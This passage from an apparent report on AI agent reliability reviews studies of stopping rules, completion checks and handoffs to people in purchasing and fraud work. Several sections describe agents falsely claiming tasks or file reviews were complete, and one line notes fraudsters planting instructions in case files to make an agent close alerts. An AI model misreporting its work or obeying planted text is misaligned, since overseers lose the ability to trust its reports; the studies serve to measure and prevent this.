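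Reports from real software suggest that the general types of fault are common. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) examined 771 problems with tool actions reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In 41% of them an outside service or tool failed, and in 20% the agent misused a tool. A repeated action that nobody noticed would not have been reported, so it would be missing from these figures.

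Agents can fail in production without a network fault. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) uses technical documentation to examine how routine restarts, replacements and shutdowns can break agents that otherwise work correctly. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) draws on 22 incident reports about silent failures in one live agent system. These sources support testing for lost state, but they do not give a failure rate for purchasing or shipping. A firm can get closer to such a rate by interrupting its own agent in a carrier's test system, with the same keys, delays and lookups as the live system.

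## How often agents report unfinished work as done, and checks that prevent it

An agent can report unfinished work as done even when every tool call succeeds. The harness may then end the run without checking, because most stopping rules rely on a signal from the model.

### How frameworks decide that an agent has finished

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* compares 17 frameworks, the software kits that developers use to build agents. In 13 of them, the run normally ends when the model gives a signal, usually in one of these forms:

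- No further tool call. OpenAI's Agents SDK and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK treat a reply without a tool call as the final answer.
- A finishing tool. In Hugging Face's smolagents, the model ends the run by calling a tool named "final_answer".
- An agreed phrase. CAMEL ends the run when a message contains "CAMEL_TASK_DONE".

Three frameworks leave the decision to ordinary software. LlamaIndex's workflows, for example, stop when they reach an end event defined by the developer. The documentation for CrewAI, the remaining framework, gives a step limit but no rule for normal completion. Several others also have step limits, and the default in Vercel's AI SDK is 20. A limit prevents endless loops, but a run that reaches it may still be unfinished. The frameworks were chosen because they are well known, not sampled at random, so the count does not show how common each rule is in live systems.

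OpenHands, a coding agent, marks a run as "finished" when the model replies with text and no tool call, although it also has a "stuck" status. Under this rule, if the scanner agent wrote "I'll place the order once I have confirmed the budget" and called no tool, the harness would mark the purchase as finished.

The researchers also tested four stopping rules on 12 simulated tasks with eight models, running each rule 576 times. A run stalled when the model returned control to a user who had nothing to add.

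| Stopping rule | Tasks completed | Runs that stalled |
|---|---|---|
| The model must end each reply with a progress marker, and a missing marker ends the run | 40.8% | 33.3% |
| A reply without a tool call returns control to the user | 53.8% | 45.5% |
| Software checks the task's state and tells the model to continue if it is unfinished | 40.8% | 59.0% |
| The same, but the message also tells the model to use default values for missing details | 81.1% | 18.6% |

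Under the marker rule, 22.7% of runs ended because the model left out the marker, and 1.6% because it claimed completion too early. Checking the task's state worked best, but only with permission to fill in missing details. That is risky in purchasing, where a default could be the wrong vendor or delivery address. A purchasing harness should instead show the agent which required item is missing and let it ask the supervisor.

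### Whether models can report their progress

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* also examined progress reports on τ²-bench's telecom tasks. Each reply had to end with a tag for one of four stages: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. Software worked out the correct tag from the state of the simulated phone and account. The table covers five models that usually included a tag and shows how often they chose the correct one.

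| Model | Correct when the task was partly done | Correct when the task was complete |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.7% | 63.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 48.1% |

The older models usually gave the wrong tag partway through a task. They mostly named a stage that had already passed, but sometimes reported that the task was complete. The newer models did much better partway through but often failed to report completion. The GPT-6 Astra figures depend on a correction, because the model wrapped every reply in a data format that the original parser could not read. A harness using that parser would have found no valid tags.

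A model's report can change even when the task's progress does not. In a separate test of nine models, one step of a task remained unfinished. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when the researchers removed the tool for that step and told the model that another system would handle it. The models may have taken "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do. The scanner agent leaves deliveries to the warehouse, so it may likewise report the purchase as complete when it has only placed the order.

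### How often failed runs end with a claim of success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) provides the largest count of false successes, based on 9,876 public τ²-bench runs by eight models. The benchmark compares the final state of its simulated systems with the correct result, so a failed run counts as failed whatever the agent wrote, but a run that reaches the right result by breaking procedure still counts as a success.

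Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 were false successes. That is 36% of failures but only about 6% of all runs.

| Tasks | Runs | Failed runs | False successes as a share of failures | False successes as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records, and the customer has to rely on its messages. In the telecom tasks, the customer can test the phone and tell the agent that it still does not work. This may explain the gap, but Advani treats it as a hypothesis because telecom is the only group of tasks where the customer can run such a test, and it may differ in other ways. If the explanation is right, a firm could reduce false successes by letting the supervisor look up the scanner order in the purchasing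 system.

The share of failures that were false successes also varied widely by model. It was 13% for GPT-5.2, between 30% and 35% for two Claude models, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model often reasoned in writing that an action should have worked, when it could have checked whether it had. None of these models is among the strongest as of December 2026.

To sort the failures, Advani searched each closing message for phrases such as "successfully" or "has been", and for admissions such as "I cannot". A failed run with only the first kind of phrase counted as a false success. A person who checked 200 of these labels agreed with 91.5% of them. A weakness of this method is that it also counts failed runs in which the agent truthfully reports one change but misses another. For example, an agent might correctly write "your refund has been processed" but forget to cancel the second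 flight.

Advani also studied AppWorld, a set of simulated tasks with email, payment and shopping apps. Agents there record "success" or "fail" in a database field, so their wording doesn't need interpreting. Of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, 1,425 (76%) were marked "success". About seven in ten "success" entries were false. These runs used models from 2024 and only the two agent designs that ever recorded a failure. Two other designs recorded "success" every time they finished, which makes the field useless as a check for those designs.

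### Model judges and text classifiers

A common way to catch false successes is to have a second model read the log and judge whether the agent finished. Advani scored such judges by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best score across five judge models and five prompts was 0.64. Giving the judges the full specification of the correct result did not raise that score.

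The judges gave too much weight to confident wording. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 rated runs with confident closing messages as far more complete than runs in which the agent reported a problem, regardless of what had happened. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so stronger ones may do better. But a judge that reads only the log has no evidence beyond what the agent collected. If the scanner agent never looked up its order, the log cannot show whether the order exists.

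A simple text classifier, which learns from word patterns in labelled runs, scored about 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. It took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge. When it flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. At those rates, it would catch 50 false successes in 1,000 runs and miss about 19. If each review costs $12, the firm would pay $24 for every false success it found.

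Advani reports that the best judge, also flagging 10% of runs, found only 13% of false successes. That figure is not comparable with the classifier's 72% because false successes were much more common in the judge's test. The reported precision implies that they made up about 45% of runs there, but about 7% in the classifier's test. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs in the judge's test would have found only about 22% of the false successes. The AUROC scores, 0.83 for the classifier and 0.64 for the judge, are a fairer comparison because AUROC does not depend on how common false successes are.

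The classifier may also have partly relearned the labels. Every false success contains one of the confident phrases by definition, while a real success need not. Advani used three controls for this problem:

- Removing the 30 most useful words and phrases lowered the score only from 0.940 to 0.939. Runs of the same task could appear in both training and test data here, which raises both scores.
- Training on everything except the closing message gave 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone.
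- In AppWorld, where the labels came from the status field and the classifier saw only the sequence of tool calls, it scored 0.95.

The first two controls make it unlikely that the classifier relied only on the labelling phrases. The AppWorld score is less useful because the classifier was separating false claims of success from failures the agent had admitted, which a harness can do by reading the status field.

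A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored only about 0.7. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the score to between 0.79 and 0.83. To label those examples, a firm would have to check its system of record. If that check is quick, the firm may as well run it after every task. A classifier is more useful when checking is slow, for example when somebody has to phone a carrier.

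### Claims to have read everything

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested newer models with OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent must review files such as a software team's backlog or the code of a payments service. All the files fit in each model's context, and nothing is broken or missing. A file counted as read if the agent received even one line found only in that file.

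Across 12 models and 1,140 runs, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent either reported that the review was complete or did not mention the gap. The table gives shares of all runs.

| Model | Read every file | Falsely claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 36% | 0% | 25% |
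| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 39% | 1% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 34% | 22% | 3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 8% | 54% | 20% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 36% | 19% | 13% |

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that warned the reader their review was incomplete missed even more, 77%.

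Requiring agents to share the work with helper agents increased the number of complete reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports were misleading, depending on the model.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards reports that look successful. A grader that sees only the final report may score an honest admission of a gap lower than a false claim of completeness. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been easy enough that models always did what they reported, so training never penalized false claims. The experiment tested neither explanation. OpenAI has attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and responded by training models to admit when a task is impossible. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. OpenAI's training may not have covered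 work that is possible but tedious.

These rates come from demanding tasks. The researchers enlarged the sets of files because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly with Claude Opus. The results are more relevant to an agent that must compare 60 vendor contracts or check a month of carrier invoices than to one making a short purchase with six tool calls, where there is less to skip. In such long reviews, the harness can compare its log of opened files with the list of required files and reject a false claim of a full review without using another model.

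### Making the agent prove that it has finished

In Liu's design, evidence-carrying termination, the agent must support every part of its final claim with a recorded tool result. Ordinary software then decides whether it may stop. The process has five steps:

1. Before the run, a person lists the required items. For each one, the list specifies which records count as evidence and which calculations the agent may use. The agent cannot change the list.
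2. During the run, software saves each tool result in a ledger. An entry includes an identifier, the call that produced the result, whether the call succeeded, and which item and period it covers.
3. To finish, the agent submits a certificate. For each required item, it gives a value, the ledger entries that support it and the calculation used.
4. Software checks that the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger, that no item is missing, and that every cited entry exists, succeeded and covers the right subject.
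5. Software repeats each calculation from the ledger, a step called deterministic replay. If every result matches, the agent may stop. Otherwise the software returns "continue" with the reason.

A certificate for the scanner order could look like this. It would also carry an identifier for the purchase request, and codes that are calculated from the task description and the ledger and change if either one changes. The last column is an addition to Liu's design.

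| Required item | Agent's value | Evidence | Calculation | Value the firm requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders for this request | 1 | Entry 8: search of the purchasing system after ordering | Count the orders | 1 |
| Vendor | V-204 | Entry 9: order 5071, read back from the purchasing system | Copy | V-204, from the contract |
| Quantity | 40 | Entry 9 | Copy | 40 |
| Order total | $18,000 | Entry 9 | Copy | $18,000 |
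| Approved amount minus order total | $0 | Entry 5: the manager's approval, and entry 9 | Subtract | $0 or more |

If the agent ordered 400 scanners and wrote "40" in the certificate, the replay would find 400 in entry 9 and reject the claim. But if the agent wrote "400", the claim would match the evidence and pass. Liu's tasks are requests for information, so the software needs to check only that each answer follows from the records. An order must also match what the manager approved, so the certificate needs the last column.

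Liu first tested the design on 36 simulated tasks, each with eight faults, such as a missing answer, evidence about the wrong subject or a value changed after retrieval. This gave 288 cases in which the agent should not have stopped and claimed completion. Evidence-carrying termination accepted none of them, while a completion check from an existing agent program accepted 252. That check was a weak baseline, since trusting the agent's "done" signal also accepted 252. A language model that read the full log accepted 56, but it also rejected 18 of 36 correct results, while Liu's verifier rejected none.

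Most of the faults matched checks that Liu had built into the verifier, so the zero result shows mainly that those checks work. With the replay check removed, the verifier accepted all 36 cases with an altered value. With the check for missing items removed, it accepted all 36 incomplete answers.

The table shows the results of 66 live runs in which the agent started with work that was unfinished but still possible to complete, and another 66 in which the work was already done at the start.

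| Method | Stopped too early, of 66 unfinished starts | Wrongly continued, of 66 finished starts | Correctly completed, of all 132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing program | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Language model that reads the full log | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 0 | 97 |

Evidence-carrying termination prevented every premature claim, but 35 of its 66 unfinished tasks still ended incomplete. In purchasing, those 35 tasks would need more time or a handoff. Each run used about one more model decision, 4,653 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds than with the existing program, and cost about a quarter of a cent more. For the scanner order, the cost of writing and maintaining the list of required items would matter far more.

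The certificate is also only as reliable as that list. If the firm leaves out the first row, two identical orders could pass. The software that fills the ledger must record results accurately, because the verifier cannot detect a false entry that agrees with everything else. If the vendor cancels order 5071 a minute after the agent reads it, the certificate still passes, because the ledger shows the order as it was when the agent read it. All of Liu's tasks were synthetic, and the live runs covered only 22 tasks with one model setup, so the results do not show how the method would perform on real orders.

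### Checks that work out the requirements themselves

Writing a list for every kind of task is impractical when an agent does varied office work. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) instead starts a second agent when the main agent tries to finish. This checker receives the original instruction and can inspect the computer, but it cannot edit files. It also cannot see the main agent's messages, so a confident account of the work cannot influence it. The checker can send the main agent back to work up to three times. In one calendar task, it found only 8 of 14 events in the calendar, although a separate downloaded file contained all of them.

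The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 on 108 long desktop tasks, of which 105 reached the checker. In its final verdicts, the checker rejected only 8 of the 76 faulty results and passed the other 68. It also wrongly rejected 1 of the 29 correct results. Only 28 of the 96 results it approved were fully correct, though some of the faulty results were partly right.

The checker still helped a little. It sent agents back to work on 28 tasks, and six of those ended in success. Without it, the success rate fell from 26.9% to 23.1%, a difference of four tasks.

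Yang and colleagues found that the checker was good at noticing missing files, unsaved changes and results in the wrong place, but poor at noticing wrong values, because it often read the same source in the same way and repeated the main agent's mistake. In purchasing, if the supervisor's request gives an ambiguous name for an old scanner model, the checker and the main agent may choose the same wrong replacement. Checking the choice against a required value taken from the contract would catch that error, but rereading the request might not.

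*StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checks each part of a task before the agent moves on. A planner chooses the next goal, an actor attempts it, and only a verifier can mark it as achieved. The verifier can also remove that mark if later work undoes the result. In one task, the actor seemed to have exported an image, but the verifier found no file and kept the goal open until the image was on the disk.

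On 354 runs with Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, this verifier recognized 81% of correct final results, compared with 67% for one that saw only screenshots. The scores imply that roughly 28% of the results it accepted were wrong, about the same share as with screenshots. Checking files and application data therefore reduced wrongful rejections but did little to make acceptances more reliable.

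Wu and colleagues also reviewed 100 mid-task cases in which the two verifiers disagreed. The verifier that examined files and data was right in 63 cases, and the one that used screenshots was right in 31. Some of the errors by the files-and-data verifier came from outdated readings, so a harness should reread the system of record just before it accepts a result.

These two systems and Liu's were tested on different tasks with different models, so their error rates don't show which works best. The results do suggest that exact checks suit a firm that places thousands of similar orders, since it can write the required items once. For one-off office tasks, a second agent can find missing or unsaved work, but its approval is weak evidence that the values are right.

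### Agents that carry on after the work is done

An agent can also make the opposite error and keep taking steps after it has completed the task. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "termination miss" and distinguishes it from a step loop, in which the agent repeats earlier steps without reason, whether or not the task is complete. Reading order 5071 five times wastes a little money, but placing it again leaves the firm with 80 scanners.

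In their progress reports, newer models often fail to recognize that the work is done, or wait for someone to confirm it. In the telecom tasks, GPT-6 Astra tagged only 48.1% of its replies correctly after the work was done, and every wrong tag named an earlier stage. Excluding tasks that ended in a handoff, it never reported completion before the customer had indicated that the problem was solved. Waiting is reasonable when only the customer can confirm the result, but it is less useful in purchasing, where the supervisor may not reply for days even though the system already shows the order.

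The finding may also depend on the setting. Claude Opus 5 recognized completion in 63.6% of telecom replies but in 98.8% of cases in a scripted test from the same paper. Neither figure measures how often an agent would take a harmful extra action, because the tests scored what the models reported about their progress.

A completion check can also reject finished work. Liu's comparison model, which read the full log, did so in 21 of 66 runs, and the StructAgent verifier rejected 19% of correct results. At that 19% rate, a verifier checking 1,000 correct scanner orders would reject 190. If each rejection led to a $12 review, the reviews would cost $2,280. If the agent instead placed the order again, each duplicate could cost $18,000 until someone canceled it.

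The harness can limit this damage by allowing only read tools after a failed check until the agent identifies what is missing. Any repeated write call should reuse the original idempotency key. The harness should also test the completion condition after every write call and end the run as soon as it holds, even if the model would otherwise continue. If the agent reaches its step limit first, the harness should hand the purchase to a person along with the order number, so that nobody places a duplicate order.

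## Experiments on when models hand off and what reviewers do next

A harness can force a handoff when an agent reaches a price or step limit. A handoff that depends on doubt about a particular case is harder, because something has to detect the doubt. Several experiments test whether models detect it well, but far fewer test whether the person who receives the case then gets it right.

### How readily models hand off

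DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose formula gives the break-even threshold for a handoff, also tested eight models on records of real human decisions. The four main tasks were to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person would rate higher.

In the first of two turns, the model read a case and a hint about how predictable such cases are, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then made a yes-or-no prediction. In the second turn, it chose whether to act on that prediction or hand the case to a person. The researchers varied the accuracy in the hint to see how often each model handed off at each level.

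An implicit threshold summarizes the results, defined as the accuracy at which a model hands off half of its cases. A model with a low threshold tends to act rather than hand off. A threshold above 100% means the model would hand off most cases even if its predictions were certain to be right.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
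| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

Model size did not predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model handed off more readily than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini handed off less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. The prompts gave no costs, so no threshold here is wrong in itself. But for a bank that pays $12 for a review and loses $300 on a wrong release, the right threshold is 96%. Acting at 60% accuracy would cost that bank $120 per case on average, while handing off at 99% would cost it $12 to avoid an expected loss of $3.

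The researchers then removed the hint. If a model now handed off as often as it had with a 90% hint, they took 90% as its estimate of its own accuracy. These estimates were too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were as much as 38 percentage points too low on some loan cases and as much as 27 too high on some Wikipedia comments. Because averages can hide such errors, a bank should check a model's confidence separately for each kind of alert.

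The method infers confidence from behaviour, so it assumes that removing the hint does not also make a model more cautious. If the model does become more cautious, the method underestimates its confidence.

### Telling a model what mistakes cost

In another test, the prompt set the loss from a wrong action at four times the loss from a handoff, so a model should act only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The table shows how often two models made the choice with the lower expected loss, based on the accuracy given in the hint.

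| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen improved only with both changes. With reasoning alone, it predicted more accurately but handed off less and acted too often. The runs with extra reasoning had less precise figures because they used 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 for the others.

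Training had a larger effect. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that read the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of acting and then choose. The trained model chose the option with the lower expected cost in almost every test, including on the film task, which it had not been trained on. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the rest of the arithmetic correctly. Its score fell to about 84% across all the cost ratios tested, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as a handoff.

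So the training taught the model a calculation that a harness could do in one line of code, but not how to judge its own reliability. A bank would have to supply a reliability figure, for instance from the share of past alerts of the same kind that the agent got right.

None of these models is among the strongest available in December 2026, and real tasks often have more than two possible answers and uncertain costs. In Li's tests of interrupted tool calls, stronger models usually asked an operator when they could not look up an action's result. But those tests did not vary the costs, so they give no threshold to compare with the ones above.

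### A smaller model handing work to a larger one

An agent can also hand a task to a stronger model before involving a person. Shaikh tested such a handoff on programming tasks, using the 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. While the smaller model wrote its answer, other software estimated its chance of success from how uncertain the model was about each next token. If the estimate fell below 50%, the larger model took over the task.

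The smaller model alone solved 62.3% of the tasks, and the larger model alone solved 80.9%. Handing off 37% of the tasks to the larger model raised the share solved to 74.7%. Handing off the same share at random would have raised it to about 69%, so choosing which tasks to hand off accounted for slightly less than half of the gain.

On average, the handoff came 29% of the way through the smaller model's answer. Because the smaller model stopped early, the combined system generated 2% fewer tokens than the smaller model did alone. That comparison counts every token equally, although the larger model has nearly five times as many parameters and costs more to run.

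Early handoffs also rely on weaker evidence. The estimate separated successes from failures barely better than guessing near the start of an answer (AUROC 0.51), but improved by the end (0.76). The experiment used one pair of models and one run per task. The larger model always started from the original problem, without the smaller model's unfinished work.

### An agent that never asked for help with fraud

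Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, had an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B investigate 60 transactions that were difficult for a conventional classifier. The classifier had given them fraud scores between 0.2 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The transactions came from PaySim, a synthetic dataset of mobile payments, and half were fraudulent. The agent could read each transaction, the classifier's score and the main reasons for it, the links between accounts, and how closely the case resembled known fraudulent and legitimate ones. It then had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate".

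The agent was right in 39 cases, while treating every classifier score of 0.5 or more as fraud would have been right in 43. The agent departed from that rule eight times, each time clearing a transaction that the classifier had marked as fraud, and six of the eight were fraudulent. In one of those six, it noted that the receiving account's nine senders "could suggest a suspicious pattern", then cleared the payment because it looked more like a known legitimate one. This shows that an agent can give a coherent explanation for a wrong answer. Six mistakes against two corrections could easily be chance, so the test does not show that such agents are worse than classifiers in general.

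The agent never chose "escalate". Yet the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, was one of the two that handed off most readily in the tests by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju. They asked about the handoff as a separate question after the prediction, whereas Sharma offered it as one of three verdicts at the end of an investigation. The tasks also differed, so the reason for the contrast is uncertain. A threshold measured in one harness may not hold in another, so a bank needs to test its agent with the prompts and tools the agent will use.

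After seeing these results, Sharma tried a rule that sends a case to a person when the agent contradicts a classifier score of at least 0.65 or at most 0.35. The rule selected two cases, both agent errors, and left 19 errors among the other 58. Sending all eight disagreements to a person would have caught six of the agent's 21 errors. The classifier made the same mistake as the agent in the other 15, so comparing their answers could not reveal those errors.

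### Evidence and checks for money-laundering alerts

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, tested whether better evidence helps a language model sort money-laundering alerts into those to dismiss, monitor or escalate. Their system works in four steps:

1. Software retrieves relevant policy text, customer details, transactions and similar past cases.
2. The model recommends an outcome and cites the evidence for each claim. It must list contradictory and missing evidence separately.
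3. Software checks that every cited item exists and that amounts and dates match. If not, the model has to correct its answer.
4. The system changes or removes a key fact, such as a link to a high-risk account, and runs the case again. If the recommendation supposedly depended on that fact, it should change.

The table converts the published results into numbers per 100 suspicious alerts. The last column, F1, combines the share of suspicious alerts that a method escalates with the share of its escalations that are suspicious. A perfect score is 1.

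| Method | Suspicious alerts escalated, of 100 | False escalations alongside them | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 78 | 355 | 0.29 |
| Language model alone | 60 | 134 | 0.41 |
| Conventional model of links between accounts | 71 | 83 | 0.56 |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 73 | 76 | 0.59 |
| Language model with evidence and changed-fact checks | 75 | 67 | 0.62 |

Compared with the language model alone, the full system found 15 more suspicious alerts and halved the false escalations. At $12 per review, avoiding those false escalations would save the bank about $800. In the written explanations, the share of citations that pointed to real evidence rose from 62% to 98%, and the rate of invented policy claims fell from 14% to 2%.

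Most of the improvement came with retrieval. The model alone saw only a summary of the alert and some transactions, so it had less information as well as fewer checks. The changed-fact tests added only 0.03 to the F1 score, and Torres and colleagues report no margin of error. The alerts were synthetic, and their labels mostly distinguished suspicious from normal, so the researchers had to define "monitor" themselves. They do not name the language models, and no investigators used the system.

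### What fraud studies leave unmeasured

Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, reviewed 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation. None reported how long each decision took, what it cost in dollars, or whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy. A bank needs to know how well confidence matches accuracy to set a confidence threshold. Without time and cost figures, it cannot tell whether the agent is fast enough for a card payment or cheaper than an analyst.

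Gabani proposes that anyone who wants to put such a system into live use should be able to answer five questions:

- How quickly must the whole process finish, and what share of cases will reach the language model?
- What does each decision cost at the expected volume?
- Which outputs trigger an action, and which go to a person?
- Does the evidence support the model's explanations?
- What happens when an attacker plants instructions in the case file or corrupts the retrieved evidence?

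The last question matters for handoffs because fraudsters write some of the text in a case, such as payment references and emails. They could plant a sentence that leads an agent to close an alert it should pass to a person.

One person classified all the sources in the review. That person searched specifically for live systems in content moderation but did not search as specifically for cost and speed figures in fraud, which may explain part of the gap between the two fields. Banks may also keep their measurements private because publishing them would help fraudsters.

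### How people perform after a handoff

Only three of the 18 fraud sources in Gabani's review included evidence from people or about their use of the system. One of them measured how 750 potential victims, rather than investigators, responded to phishing warnings. Gabani wants future studies to report reviewers' accuracy, workload and over-reliance on the model, which a bank would need to know to predict what happens after a handoff.

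*FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) is a public dataset of synthetic bank-account fraud cases with decisions from 50 simulated fraud analysts, who differ in their biases and in the details they rely on. It also limits how many cases each analyst can take and includes 300 test scenarios, so researchers can compare ways of distributing alerts without paying a real team. The dataset cannot show whether real analysts become careless late in a shift or start approving whatever the agent recommends, because simulated analysts err only in the ways their designers chose.

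*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, in which customer service staff took over chats from an AI agent. When they took over after the agent had reached a technical limit, the chats lasted 19.1% longer than comparable chats that people handled from the start, while customer ratings and retrial rates were about the same. When they took over after the customer's mood had deteriorated, the chats lasted 40.8% longer, and staff were much less able to restore service quality.

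If fraud reviews lengthened in the same proportions, a $12 review would cost about $14.30 after a technical handoff and $16.90 after a late one with an angry customer. More seriously, a late handoff may leave a problem the person cannot repair. These results apply to fraud only by analogy. A customer-service worker can ask the customer what went wrong, while a fraud analyst may have only the records the agent collected.

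At an approval gate, the reviewer starts with the agent's answer, which creates a different risk. Sharma cites earlier research in which people relied too much or too little on automated systems because their trust did not always match the systems' accuracy. The coherent but wrong explanations in the PaySim test could encourage too much reliance, but the test did not include any analysts.

A bank can calculate what share of an agent's wrong releases a reviewer must catch to justify the cost of review. Suppose the agent recommends releasing a payment, is 94% likely to be right, and the expected loss without review is $18. A $12 review is worthwhile only if the analyst catches more than two-thirds of wrong releases, assuming the analyst never overturns a correct one. At 90% confidence, the threshold falls to 40%. An analyst who approves everything adds $12 per payment and prevents no losses.

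The bank could measure how often analysts catch the agent's errors by mixing 100 alerts with recommendations known to be wrong into the ordinary queue. If the analysts caught 80 of them, the true detection rate would probably be between 71% and 87%. Repeating the test on busy and quiet days would show the effect of workload. Hiding the agent's recommendation from half of the analysts would show whether reading it first makes them miss more errors.

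### What a handoff message should contain

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard format for work that people and agents share. In CHAP, a handoff message contains a summary of the task, its status, the next action, anything blocking progress and the policy rules that apply. The task is transferred only when the recipient accepts it, which prevents a case from sitting in a queue that nobody owns.

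Suppose a bank's agent has held a $300 card payment and found fraud complaints against the merchant. The first five rows of the table list what CHAP includes in a handoff. The sixth row follows the categories CHAP uses when an agent declines to decide, and the last adds the record of effects needed for a safe recovery.

| Part of the message | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether to release a $300 payment to an online electronics shop |
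| Status | On hold since 14:02; neither released nor blocked |
| Next action | Telephone the cardholder |
| Blocker | No reply to a text message sent at 14:05 |
| Rules that apply | The hold ends at 16:02; a release needs the cardholder's confirmation |
| Reason for the handoff | Insufficient evidence |
| Actions already taken | One text message sent; no change to the card |

The other reasons CHAP gives as examples are a conflict between policies and a limit on the agent's authority. Each reason calls for a different recipient. An analyst can collect missing evidence, but a manager may have to settle a policy conflict. Recording the reason also lets people tell a deliberate handoff from a crash or a timeout.

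One of CHAP's examples shows why a warning can matter more than a summary. At the end of a night shift, a support manager hands over three customer tickets. One has a note that the agent's draft quotes an outdated shipping policy and that nobody should approve it as written. An incoming manager who saw only "draft ready for approval" might send the draft.

For smaller doubts, an agent using CHAP can ask a short question with a fixed set of answers, a deadline and a default if nobody replies. For the held payment, a default of "keep holding" is safer than "release", but it still needs an end date, or a genuine customer could wait indefinitely.

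CHAP also records what the reviewing analyst did, including any change to the agent's decision, the reason for it and whether the change reworded the decision or replaced it. Frequent rewording suggests that the agent's explanations are poor, while frequent replacement suggests that its decisions are. A low rate of changes could mean that the agent is accurate or that analysts approve automatically, and planted errors can show which.

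CHAP is still a draft. Two software versions pass the same technical tests, but nobody has yet shown that its messages help people make better decisions. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that it needs trials in real workplaces and that badly designed review steps could encourage reviewers to approve mechanically.

### When one model continues another's work

A handoff message could also include the agent's full log. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Handoff Tax*, with another model as the recipient. They used two pairs of models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. In each pair, a weaker model started the work and a stronger one took over partway through. The stronger model always received the files as the weaker one had left them, but the researchers varied how much of the earlier log it could read.

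The table shows how much of the gap between the weaker and stronger models each method recovered, with the average cost per task. A method at 0% does no better than the weaker model alone, and a method at 100% matches the stronger model alone.

| What the stronger model received | Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | 47%, $1.61 | 36%, $0.36 |
| Summary by the weaker model | 60%, $0.75 | 40%, $0.27 |
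| Summary by the stronger model | 49%, $0.98 | 40%, $0.43 |
| Changed files but no log | 64%, $0.81 | 84%, $0.50 |
| Nothing; it restarted from the original problem | 100%, $0.90 | 100%, $0.51 |

With the full log, the stronger model recovered less than half of the gap in both pairs. For the Claude pair, starting again succeeded more often and cost less, even including the cost of the abandoned work. The researchers calculated the restart figures from separate runs of each model, so restarting recovers 100% of the gap by definition. Shaikh's larger model also started afresh each time, and its results might have been worse if it had inherited the smaller model's attempts.

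The log helped when a stronger model handed work to a weaker one. Removing it cut the recovered share from 50% to 28% for the Claude pair and from 79% to 53% for the GPT pair. The weaker model apparently used the log as guidance.

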